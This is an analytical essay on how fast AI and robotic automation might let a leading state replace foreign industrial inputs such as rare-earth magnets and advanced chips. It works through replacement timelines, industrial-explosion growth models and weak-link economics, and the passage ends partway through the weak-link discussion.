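# How fast AI-driven automation could let a leading state replace foreign industrial inputs

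## What it takes to replace a foreign input, and why the speed matters

Every industrial economy buys part of what its factories need from other countries. These foreign industrial inputs include refined metals, magnets, machine tools, computer chips, chipmaking machines and technical services. Buying them abroad is usually cheaper than making them at home, but it gives foreign governments leverage over the buyer, because they can forbid their firms to sell.

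Artificial intelligence could weaken foreign suppliers' hold over a country by helping it make what it now imports. AI systems could do industrial research, design production lines and eventually run the factory floor. The United States and China lead in AI, and each relies on the other and on third countries for inputs that it cannot currently make in sufficient quantity. How long that reliance would last depends on the replacement time, which is the time between deciding to replace a foreign input and producing it at home in the quantity and quality needed.

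### How dependence arises and why it restrains

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in small amounts in the strong, compact magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The United States produced more rare earth oxide than any other country until 1988, according to The Wire China's *The Magnet Makers*. In 1995 a consortium that included two Chinese companies bought Magnequench, General Motors' magnet unit, and within another decade China controlled most of the world's magnet making. The main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, lost out to cheaper Chinese production and ran into trouble with environmental regulators after leaks of slightly radioactive water, according to CBS News' *As the U.S. invests in rare earths*. The United States became dependent without anyone intending it, as buyers chose the cheaper product for years and American plants and skills dwindled.

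China used the resulting hold in April 2025, when it answered new American tariffs with export restrictions on heavy rare earths and permanent magnets. Aircraft engine makers need one of these metals, yttrium, for heat-resistant coatings. China had exported 333 tons of it to the United States in the eight months before the restrictions; in the eight months after, it exported 17, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from a Washington think tank. Ford idled its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked rare earth materials, as reported in Fortune's *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is day to day after* (2025). (The damage there was probably smaller than it sounds: according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, the company brought forward a week of downtime that it had already planned.)

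The political effect outlasted the factory stoppage. CSIS judges that the Chinese controls and the need to negotiate over them have "repeatedly restrained" Washington's use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, then paused them for a year, and in November 2026 extended the pause only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence requirement that China imposed on seven of the metals in April 2025 remains in force during the pause, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

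Farrell and Newman (2019) give a general account of such episodes in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that as firms seek efficiency, trade and information come to flow through a few hubs, because large scale lowers costs, experience accumulates where the work is already done, and newcomers connect to whoever has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet, and they exclude commodities that many sellers offer. An input therefore gives leverage when few suppliers make it and their government has the legal means to stop them from selling. Farrell and Newman also argue that hubs are hard to change in the short to medium term, partly because a rival has to persuade many users to switch together. That obstacle is weaker for a state that wants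 to replace one material for its own factories, because no one else has to switch, though the state still needs a working plant.

The harm from a cut-off depends on how the buyer can respond. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, distinguish sensitivity, the harm a buyer suffers before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has changed them. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil may suffer equally from a price rise at first, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is seriously vulnerable. A high import share is therefore poor evidence of vulnerability. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye would draw no conclusion from this without knowing what substitutes would cost "in time as well as money".

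In *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*, Kierzkowski (1988), the harm from an embargo depends mainly on how long the target takes to replace the lost imports. In the textbook model of trade, many firms in every country make every good, so a country under embargo can expand its own production at once. It loses only the gains from trade, and protecting its industries in advance would be foolish. An embargo does serious harm when economies of scale have concentrated production in one or a few foreign firms, because the target must go without the good while it builds or rebuilds an industry. If AI cut that wait to nearly zero, the real world would be closer to the textbook model and the threat of an embargo would lose most of its force.

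Foreign suppliers can restrain a leading state for about as long as it takes to replace their inputs, minus the time its stocks can cover. A country with a one-year stock of magnets and a replacement time of three years is exposed for two years. Suppliers can make the same calculation, and those who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) warn that if physical production grows fast enough, the nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. Other states' leverage over its imports is one of the few things that might slow that nation down until it replaces those imports.

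The United States and China start from different positions. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu measured how much pressure countries can exert by threatening to disrupt trade, and found that China has outsized influence while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly argues that American dominance in advanced AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe, whereas China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency on its own. Yet China's AI developers name scarce computing power, a result of American export controls, as a core constraint on their work. The United States probably has more inputs to replace, though allies supply many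 of them. China needs to replace advanced chips, which may be the hardest input of all.

Replacing an input is a much smaller task than achieving autarky, in which an economy needs no imports. Autarky would require a country to produce every input at home, along with every input to those inputs. Kierzkowski thought total strategic independence "costly, unwise, and almost impossible". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could supply itself with everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Both judgements concern a world in which people do most of the work. Even so, a state can free itself from a particular threat long before it can do without imports.

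### The steps of replacement

The first task is to recover the know-how. Patents and papers contain some of it, but much is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and have never fully written down. Governments consider this knowledge worth withholding. According to CSIS, China's October 2025 package also barred skilled nationals and proprietary technology from going to foreign rare earth projects. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, a Citigroup analyst quoted by the Taipei Times (2019) doubted that newcomers could match what Japanese suppliers had accumulated over decades. One of the three was photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. Even the leading Japanese producer said it needed up to two years to develop a new photoresist.

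Engineers then have to design a process that works at industrial scale, which is a different problem from making a good sample. Chromatography separates rare earths to very high purity in a laboratory. In a factory, it is slow, uses expensive resins, and may require operators to manage thousands of separation cycles. According to CSIS, producers therefore still rely on solvent extraction, an older and dirtier method that can handle large volumes.

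The process needs tools such as furnaces, presses, separation tanks and measuring instruments. Their lead time, the wait between order and delivery, can be many months, and the tools may themselves be foreign inputs. According to Global Rift, the Chinese controls now on pause cover some processing equipment as well as metals, so a state trying to replace a metal may first have to replace the equipment used to process it.

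Meanwhile, builders put up the plant and connect it to power and water. During the ramp-up that follows, staff tune the plant until it yields enough good product. The plant also needs raw materials, which may require a new mine or refinery with its own timetable.

Several of these steps can overlap. A state can start on raw materials on the first day. The plant can go up while toolmakers fill their orders, and operators can train during construction. Firms can order some tools before the research is complete, at the risk of buying the wrong ones. But toolmakers can't settle the details of a tool until they know roughly what the process will be, and firms can't tune a production line until the tools are in place.

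Mountain Pass shows how the sequence has gone in practice. James Litinsky and Michael Rosenthal, two hedge fund managers, took over the flooded mine in 2017, after a previous owner had spent $2 billion on the site. Their company, MP Materials, spent nearly another $1 billion and by 2023 could refine two of the magnet metals to 99.9 percent purity. It then built a magnet factory in Texas. In 2025 the Pentagon asked it to raise magnet output tenfold, and the larger plant this requires should be complete by 2028, according to CBS News. Large-scale magnet making will therefore have taken at least eleven years from the takeover. Much of the work went at a commercial pace, without emergency money, so that figure overstates the time a determined government would need. The last stage is better evidence, because the company already has the mine, the refinery and the magnet recipe, with the Pentagon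 as shareholder and customer, and still expects to need about three years for one more factory.

South Korea was also slow to replace Japanese photoresist. Its reliance on imports from Japan fell from 93.2 percent in 2018 to 65.4 percent in 2024, according to the trade publication SemiMedia (2025). It is hard to estimate a replacement time from these figures, because Japan kept selling photoresist throughout, which made replacement less urgent, and some of the decline may reflect purchases from other countries rather than Korean production. Still, after five years of official effort, Korea bought most of its photoresist from Japan, even though Japan had threatened its supply.

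### A worked timeline

To see how AI would change such a schedule, suppose that research (know-how and process design) takes 18 months, tools take 12, construction 18 and ramp-up 12. Suppose also that raw materials arrive on time and each step begins when the previous one ends.

| Step | Today, in months | AI makes research 10 times and tool-building 2 times faster | Robots also halve construction and ramp-up |
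|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tools | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Construction | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Ramp-up | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | about 38 | about 23 |

In general, a step that takes *t* months today and becomes *s* times faster will take *t*/*s* months, and the total is the sum of these terms. Making research ten times faster saves a little over 16 months. Speeding it up further would save little, since even instant research would only cut the total from 38 months to 36. Construction and ramp-up make up 30 of those 38 months, and better ideas alone do not shorten them.

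If toolmakers and builders work at the same time, the project takes only as long as the slower step, and the three totals fall to 48, about 32 and about 17 months. In the middle case, faster toolmaking then saves no time, because the tools would be ready before the building. Similarly, if a new mine takes seven years to open and is the only source of ore, the plant cannot start production before then, however quickly the other work is done.

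### Levels of AI, and three views of the speed

The columns of the table correspond roughly to three levels of AI. With today's tools, people direct the work and AI speeds up parts of it. With full automation of cognitive work, AI systems can do all research, design, planning and management at a competitive cost, while people still do the physical work. With full automation, AI and robots can do the physical work too.

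Davidson and Hadshar expect the levels to arrive in this order. Documents and computer records contain plenty of data on how people do cognitive tasks, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to produce millions of robots, even perfect ones. The levels could overlap, since AI could direct human workers before the robots arrive, for example by watching through cameras and giving each worker advice in real time. Construction in the middle column might then be somewhat faster than the table shows.

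In December 2026, AI is between the first level and the second. The strongest models work as agents on long software and research tasks, and leading laboratories use them to develop the next models faster. Rhodium Group describes this practice as an early form of recursive self-improvement. People still steer and check much of this work. Physical work is much further from full automation. People build the plants, install the machines and do most of the tuning.

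There are three views of what would follow from the higher levels. The first is that a leader could replace almost any foreign input within a few years, because robots that build robots would multiply fast. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the doubling time at around a year, even with present physical technology. The second is that replacement would take a decade or more, because it can go no faster than the scarcest essential input allows, and cheap AI would do little to speed that up. The third is that the leader needs to replace only the inputs whose loss would do serious harm, and can keep buying the rest for as long as it expects others to keep selling them.

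## The case for replacement within a few years

The forecasts of fastest growth start from the premise that a country can manufacture machines but not workers. Today, an economy that keeps building factories eventually runs out of people to staff them. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could produce the robots for the next factories. Growth would then depend on how quickly the existing factories, machines and infrastructure could reproduce themselves. Researchers who expect this to happen fast call it an industrial explosion. They estimate the size of the whole economy, not the replacement of particular imports. But if industry doubled every year, it seems natural to expect that a leading state could soon make almost anything it now buys abroad.

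### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. They estimate the gain in output by multiplying three rough factors. Better direction could roughly double the output of the average worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean. Better planning could bring ordinary firms up to the level of top firms, which are about three times as productive as the mean. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could take up manual work and double that workforce. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. In the forum version of their note, they suggest that this tenfold gain could come within a few years.

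Ten is probably too high. The factors overlap, because a firm's productivity depends partly on its workers. Many plants are also not short of labour. A refinery that already runs day and night, for example, would get little extra output from better-directed staff. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, allows for a much smaller gain from the same kind of improvement. In American statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close roughly a third of that gap. For a state that wants to replace an import, the first stage may matter more because well-directed crews could build and tune new plants faster.

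In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the manual work. A network of factories makes parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the whole network has reproduced itself, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long this would take.

Davidson and Hadshar begin by comparing the capital in American manufacturing with its yearly value added, which is the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys. In 2022 the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the sector would take about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as its capital is worth. (They print both figures in billions, but the unit must be trillions, because Binder's data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put all private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion.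 The ratio is the same either way.) The estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but they think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do the work of six workers, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. That estimate is too optimistic, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, whose cost the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, and the charge rises tenfold. Building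 factories in a hurry also costs more. With these corrections the doubling time is one to two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management might halve it. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things much faster than large ones can. Growth would already have accelerated by then, because robots get cheaper as firms make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and each takes a year at first, robots multiply eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and again in the nine months after that. If this pattern continued, growth would become infinitely fast after six years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the acceleration would stop at doubling times of days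 or weeks, roughly as fast as fruit flies and rats multiply in good conditions.

This upper limit matters little for imports. If a leader still depended on a foreign machine after its industry had grown 64-fold, the reason would not be a shortage of factories or robots, so even faster growth would hardly help. The early years matter much more, and the estimate from manufacturing is crude for those years. It counts a dairy's value added as if the dairy could make lathes, and it omits the mines and power stations that manufacturing depends on.

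### The growth rate of a self-reproducing economy

Binder deals with both problems in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. The aluminium entries, for example, show what smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

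Everything an economy produces has to go somewhere, and Binder writes this as a material balance. Let *x* be the list of yearly outputs, one for each sector. Then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c* + *n*

Here *Ax* is the materials and services industries use up in production, and *Dx* is the equipment that replaces worn-out equipment. *B* gives the capital each sector needs per unit of yearly output, so an economy growing at rate *g* must add *gBx* of new capital each year. Household consumption is *c* and exports are *n*.

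To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero, which leaves

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*

The left side is the output that remains after replacing what production uses up and wears out, and the right side is what growth requires. Finding a mix of outputs *x* for which the two sides match in every sector with the same *g* is a generalized eigenvalue problem. A standard theorem guarantees that only one mix with positive output in every sector does this. Its *g* is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

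Suppose an economy has only two sectors, one that makes machines (counting buildings as machines) and one that supplies energy. Producing one machine a year requires one machine in place and 0.2 units of energy. Supplying one unit of energy a year requires five machines, because power generation is capital-intensive. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the machine sector makes 100 machines a year, it needs 100 machines in place and 20 units of energy. Supplying that energy takes another 100 machines, so the economy has 200. Of the 100 new machines, 20 replace worn-out ones and 80 add to the stock, so the economy grows at a rate *g* of 80/200, or 0.4 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about 1.7 years. No other division of the machines allows faster steady growth, because putting more of them in power stations would waste energy and putting fewer there would leave some machine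 plants idle.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same calculation to 398 sectors, plus two that replace human labour, one making robots and the other running data centres. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, and that a server costing $425,000, with its building and power supply, replaces about 130. For the results below, Binder also assumes that every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilization, with pauses for maintenance.

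| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Also delays in building and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Also consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

If plants kept their current operating hours, the rate in the fourth row would be 0.45, which gives a doubling time of about a year and a half. If they ran continuously, the rate would be 0.95, and the doubling time would be about nine months.

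The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on growth in Binder's model. When he makes both robot bodies and the computing needed to replace labour ten times as expensive, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half. The computing figure could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, because it comes from a 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, but he expects such costs to fall quickly.

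The result also holds outside the United States. Binder finds growth rates of 0.54 for the United States, 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for Germany, assuming free labour and present working hours and using a coarser set of tables. He found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to capital.

### Building lags and better methods

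A building lag slows growth because the materials in an unfinished plant produce nothing. The output lost to this delay depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. If the economy doubles every ten months, tying up capital in a two-year project means missing more than a doubling of output.

If new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the economy has to commit resources to it when output is smaller by a factor of exp(*gL*). In the two-sector economy, which grows at 0.4 per year without a lag, the growth rate with a lag satisfies *g* × exp(*gL*) = 0.4. A one-year lag reduces *g* to about 0.30 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.3 years. In the full model, without depletion, a one-year lag for structures alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49.

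These lags are shorter than construction times because builders add materials gradually, so the average piece of a plant sits idle for only about half the construction period. The six-month lag for structures in the table therefore corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

Lags matter more as growth gets faster. If better machines doubled the two-sector economy's growth without a lag, from 0.4 to 0.8, growth with a one-year lag would rise only from 0.30 to 0.49. Better machines do not shorten the lag, so it would take up a larger share of the time the economy needs to double.

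All of this assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital grew slowly. Binder argues in his essay that growth would be considerably faster if the methods changed. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Equipment can be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine's thirtieth year of service is worth almost nothing. Cheap robot labour can also replace expensive special-purpose machinery. With such changes, his central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

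That range is less certain than the figures in the table. Removing what only human workers need raises growth to 0.88 under fast building schedules, and Binder trusts this step most. His estimates of how much designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. He also hasn't recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the new methods.

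Some of the extra speed comes from old technology. American industry in 1947 used much less capital per unit of output than it does now, so for some goods the cheapest method in a robot economy would be an old one. Binder has a computer choose among production methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, and it often picks the oldest for heavy industrial goods. But he could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors across time, and robots and computing require 2017 methods because the earlier economies could not make them. Older methods could therefore help relieve a shortage of steel or aluminium, but not of advanced chips.

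### The first doubling from today's economy

The growth rates so far assume an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix. To reach it, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output to about 17 percent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

In the two-sector economy, a poor starting mix can delay growth by years. Suppose it begins with the same 200 machines, but only 40 of them make machines. The other 160 are in power stations, most of which serve households. At first, the economy makes 40 machines a year and needs 20 of them to replace worn-out ones, so its stock grows by 10 percent a year instead of 40 percent. If households keep their present energy supply and everything else goes into expansion, energy output takes about 5 years to double. Doubling again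 takes 2.5 years, because by then many more of the machines are making machines.

Binder's model of the transition, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, behaves similarly. He groups the economy into 71 sectors, keeps consumption at or above its present level, and calculates the fastest path from the current mix to the best one. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, since the country makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows slowest of the essential sectors because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. With an average lag of half a year and half of output reinvested, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

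Other assumptions move the first doubling by a couple of years. It takes 2.4 years if new capital comes into use at once and the economy reinvests as much as it can, but 6.7 years if new capital takes a year to come into use and the economy reinvests only 30 percent of output. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent does not speed up the doubling, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at most, even if almost nothing is lost. Much of the existing stock is housing, which is no use for building factories. In the cases Binder considers most plausible, energy output doubles in roughly four to five years.

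This slow start weakens one of the strategic claims in Binder's essay. He observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, which holds once the economy has the right mix. At the start of the transition in the two-sector economy, a two-year lead means about 19 percent more energy and 77 percent more machines. A leading state would have time to outgrow its rivals only if its lead lasted well into the transition, or if it had already rebuilt its industry for growth.

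The transition also begins from a mature, fully automated economy. Binder notes that the first automated building projects might go slowly while firms learn to run them. But industry may shift towards automation and capital goods before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

When any of this could begin is a separate question. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected in April 2025 that AI with full human abilities would arrive only after 2045, but they too expected the economy to double every year or two once it did. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems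 right, because Binder calculates what existing production methods would allow if labour were cheap and owners reinvested heavily, but doesn't estimate how likely either condition is.

### From a growing economy to a particular import

Neither of Binder's models tests what happens when foreign suppliers stop selling. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy is closed from the start. The American tables count everything industries use, whether it comes from home or abroad, so Binder in effect assumes that the country can already make every product in them with the methods and costs of the matching American sector. In the second part, he holds net exports fixed, so existing trade continues and only production above today's level has to come from home. An embargo would fall between these two cases, in the years when the country still needed foreign inputs but could no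 longer buy them.

Suppose that every machine in the two-sector economy contains a foreign part worth a thousandth of the machine's value. If home industry can make that part at ten times the foreign cost, growth falls only slightly, from 0.40 to about 0.396. If home industry can't make the part and has no substitute, machine output falls to zero once stocks run out. An input's share of total cost is a good guide to the harm only in the first case. The yttrium in aircraft engine coatings, for example, is a tiny expense for the American economy, but engine makers had no quick way to do without it.

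Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a reasonable reply to people who expect some task to resist automation, provided most workers can learn that task. It applies less well to a foreign embargo, because displaced workers cannot replace a missing lithography machine and could help build one only once someone knew how.

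The calculation also leaves out that knowledge. Binder, writing as djbinder, says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already done. He also holds production methods fixed, so every sector starts with a working method for making its product. A country that has never made a particular chemical or machine has no such method. Supporters of the fast view can answer that AI able to do any research would soon work out what was missing or find a way around it. They may be right, but that is a separate claim about research and process development, and Binder's growth rates are not evidence for it.

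Binder's assumptions about time also favour speed. In the cases with doubling times of four to eight months, he assumes no regulatory delay and physical work as fast as the fastest examples on record. He also counts only the time it takes to make equipment, which is about three months for a power transformer, though buyers may wait years for delivery. This is defensible for steady growth, since an automated economy could build more transformer plants until the queue disappeared, but a country cut off from an input next year would have to include the queue in its replacement time.

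In its summary of the interview with Binder, Forethought describes yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. That may be true of rules that make plants more expensive, because the 2017 data already include compliance costs. But rules that delay the start of work can hold back production however fast the rest of the economy grows. If a country takes three years to decide whether to permit its only refinery for some metal, it gets nothing from that refinery during that time.

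The sectors are broad enough to hide a critical product, because an input-output model counts a dollar's worth of one product in a category the same as a dollar's worth of any other. This works well enough for steel beams but badly for machinery, where a country may produce many kinds of machine and lack the one it needs. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Value Chain*, an OECD paper by Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues (2022), explains that the basic international tables include chips in a broad electronics and computing industry. The researchers had to separate chips out with detailed national and trade data, and they still list the level of aggregation and the dependence on machinery as weaknesses of their approach.

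Binder's American tables are much finer, with 398 sectors, but his capital data cover only about 70 industries. Each sector is given the capital per dollar of output of the larger industry it belongs to, so a chip plant gets the same ratio as electronics manufacturing in general. Advanced chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world, so this probably understates the capital needed to expand them. The error may not change the model's estimate of economic growth much, because chip plants are a small part of total capital. But it makes the model a poor tool for estimating how soon a country could make its own chips.

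### The dispute over advanced chips

A reader raised the same issue in a comment on the first part of Binder's series. The reader had thought that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. Binder replied that he did not see how chips would be the bottleneck in an economy with the best mix of industries, because they are a small share of the capital required, even at pessimistic costs, and a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. He was also sceptical that chips would be a bottleneck in the transition from today's industrial base, but admitted that he had not studied this in detail and that the problem might be "hidden within a larger sector".

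The reader was not persuaded. They answered that everything depends on whether much more spending can make up for the difficulty of expanding a very complex industry with long lead times, and thought the limit might come only after several doublings. Another reader suggested treating the most advanced chips separately. Their finest patterns are printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and this EUV lithography might be hard to expand, while production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to increase.

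Binder's point about lead times is correct for an industry that already exists. If a plant takes three years to build and a country wants its chip output to double each year, it can start eight times as many plants now as it would need if plants opened immediately. Output then keeps pace with the rest of the economy. But a country with no working chip plant today will have none for three years, however many it starts. And if every plant needs a machine that only a foreign firm can make, starting more plants does not remove that dependence.

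The current AI boom gives some support to the objection. Cloud companies have told TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, that its silicon is now their bottleneck. These customers had begun work on their power supply five or six years earlier, according to remarks by TSMC's management in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. So even very rich buyers have been unable to get more chips quickly. This evidence is limited because Stratechery links the shortage to TSMC's own capital spending, which means more investment a few years earlier might have prevented it, and because robots played no part in building those plants.

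### When growth shortens replacement

Replacement time has two parts that growth affects very differently: the wait for the first working plant, and the expansion from that plant to the full quantity. If the first plant covers a fraction *f* of the country's needs, and output of that product then doubles every *d* years, the replacement time is roughly

time to the first working plant + *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

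If a first plant covers a tenth of the need, output must double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to cover all of it. This expansion takes about 3.3 years if output doubles yearly, and about 2.2 years if it doubles every eight months. Studies of the industrial explosion mostly concern this second term, the expansion time. They suggest that a leader with full automation would have plenty of robots, machinery and buildings to expand. They don't estimate the first term, the time needed to get a first plant working. Where there is no home output, expansion can't begin until the state has acquired the know-how and special tools and tuned the new process.

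A government can make output of one product double faster than the whole economy by giving it priority over everything else. MP Materials plans a tenfold expansion over three years, which amounts to a doubling about every eleven months. That is roughly as fast as Binder's automated economy, but with human workers and today's technology. It is possible because the plant is tiny compared with the American economy and can draw on the rest of it for equipment and builders. A country can also build ten plants at once, though it then risks repeating the same mistake in all of them.

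Fast growth would mainly help by letting a government do this for many products at once. Today a magnet programme competes with chip plants, shipyards and power stations for engineers, electricians and machine tools. In an economy with abundant robots and rapidly growing machinery output, far fewer of these projects would have to wait for one another. Binder's transition model suggests that this competition would begin to ease before the whole economy had doubled, because machinery and metals would expand first.

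China could probably pass through the transition sooner than the United States, because manufacturing and construction already make up a larger part of its economy and the American delay comes mostly from having too little capacity to make capital goods. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build general AI but still win in industry, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. But faster growth would help China least with the advanced chips it lacks, because it has to recreate lithography machines before it can build many more chip plants. Many of the American gaps, such as magnets and refined rare earths, are in products that domestic plants already make on a small scale. A large supply of robots and machinery could considerably shorten the time needed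 to replace those imports, even if the whole economy took five years to double for the first time.

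## The case for a decade or more: the scarcest input sets the pace

People who expect replacement to take a decade or more can accept that robots could multiply fast. They argue that a country with plenty of robots, steel and electricity still can't make a product if it lacks one essential machine or material, and that more of everything else does little to help. Economists call such an obstacle a weak link. They developed the idea to explain economic growth, so applying it to an embargo takes a few steps.

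### Weak links and economic growth

Total growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else holds production back, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The classic example of such a weak link is the O-ring, a rubber seal that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of development after it.

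Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this logic into a model of the American economy. Production needs a fixed set of tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Machines improve much faster than people, so growth comes mainly from handing more tasks to machines. Growth also pays for research, which improves the machines and makes further automation worthwhile. This loop slows when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, which the model measures with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, one task cannot stand in for another at all. At any value below one, no amount of one task can make up for the complete absence of another.

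Suppose AI made some tasks infinitely productive, and that those tasks had accounted for a share *s* of all costs. If nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 20 percent at 0.3.

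To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated the past pace of automation. They had ChatGPT list 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines had taken over, and by what year. On this measure, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If AI continues this pattern, growth accelerates slowly. In the January 2026 version of the paper, output per person is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gains shrank to about 3 and 13 percent.

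These figures depend heavily on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier automation. The March version also has a second case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even in the slower January version, a one-time 25 percent rise in research productivity increases the gain from 4 percent to 22 percent by 2040. The measure of past automation is also shaky, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call it "heroic".

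There is better evidence that the elasticity is below one. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts the model but rejects its timetable. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering because the remaining weak links would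 no longer be human labour.

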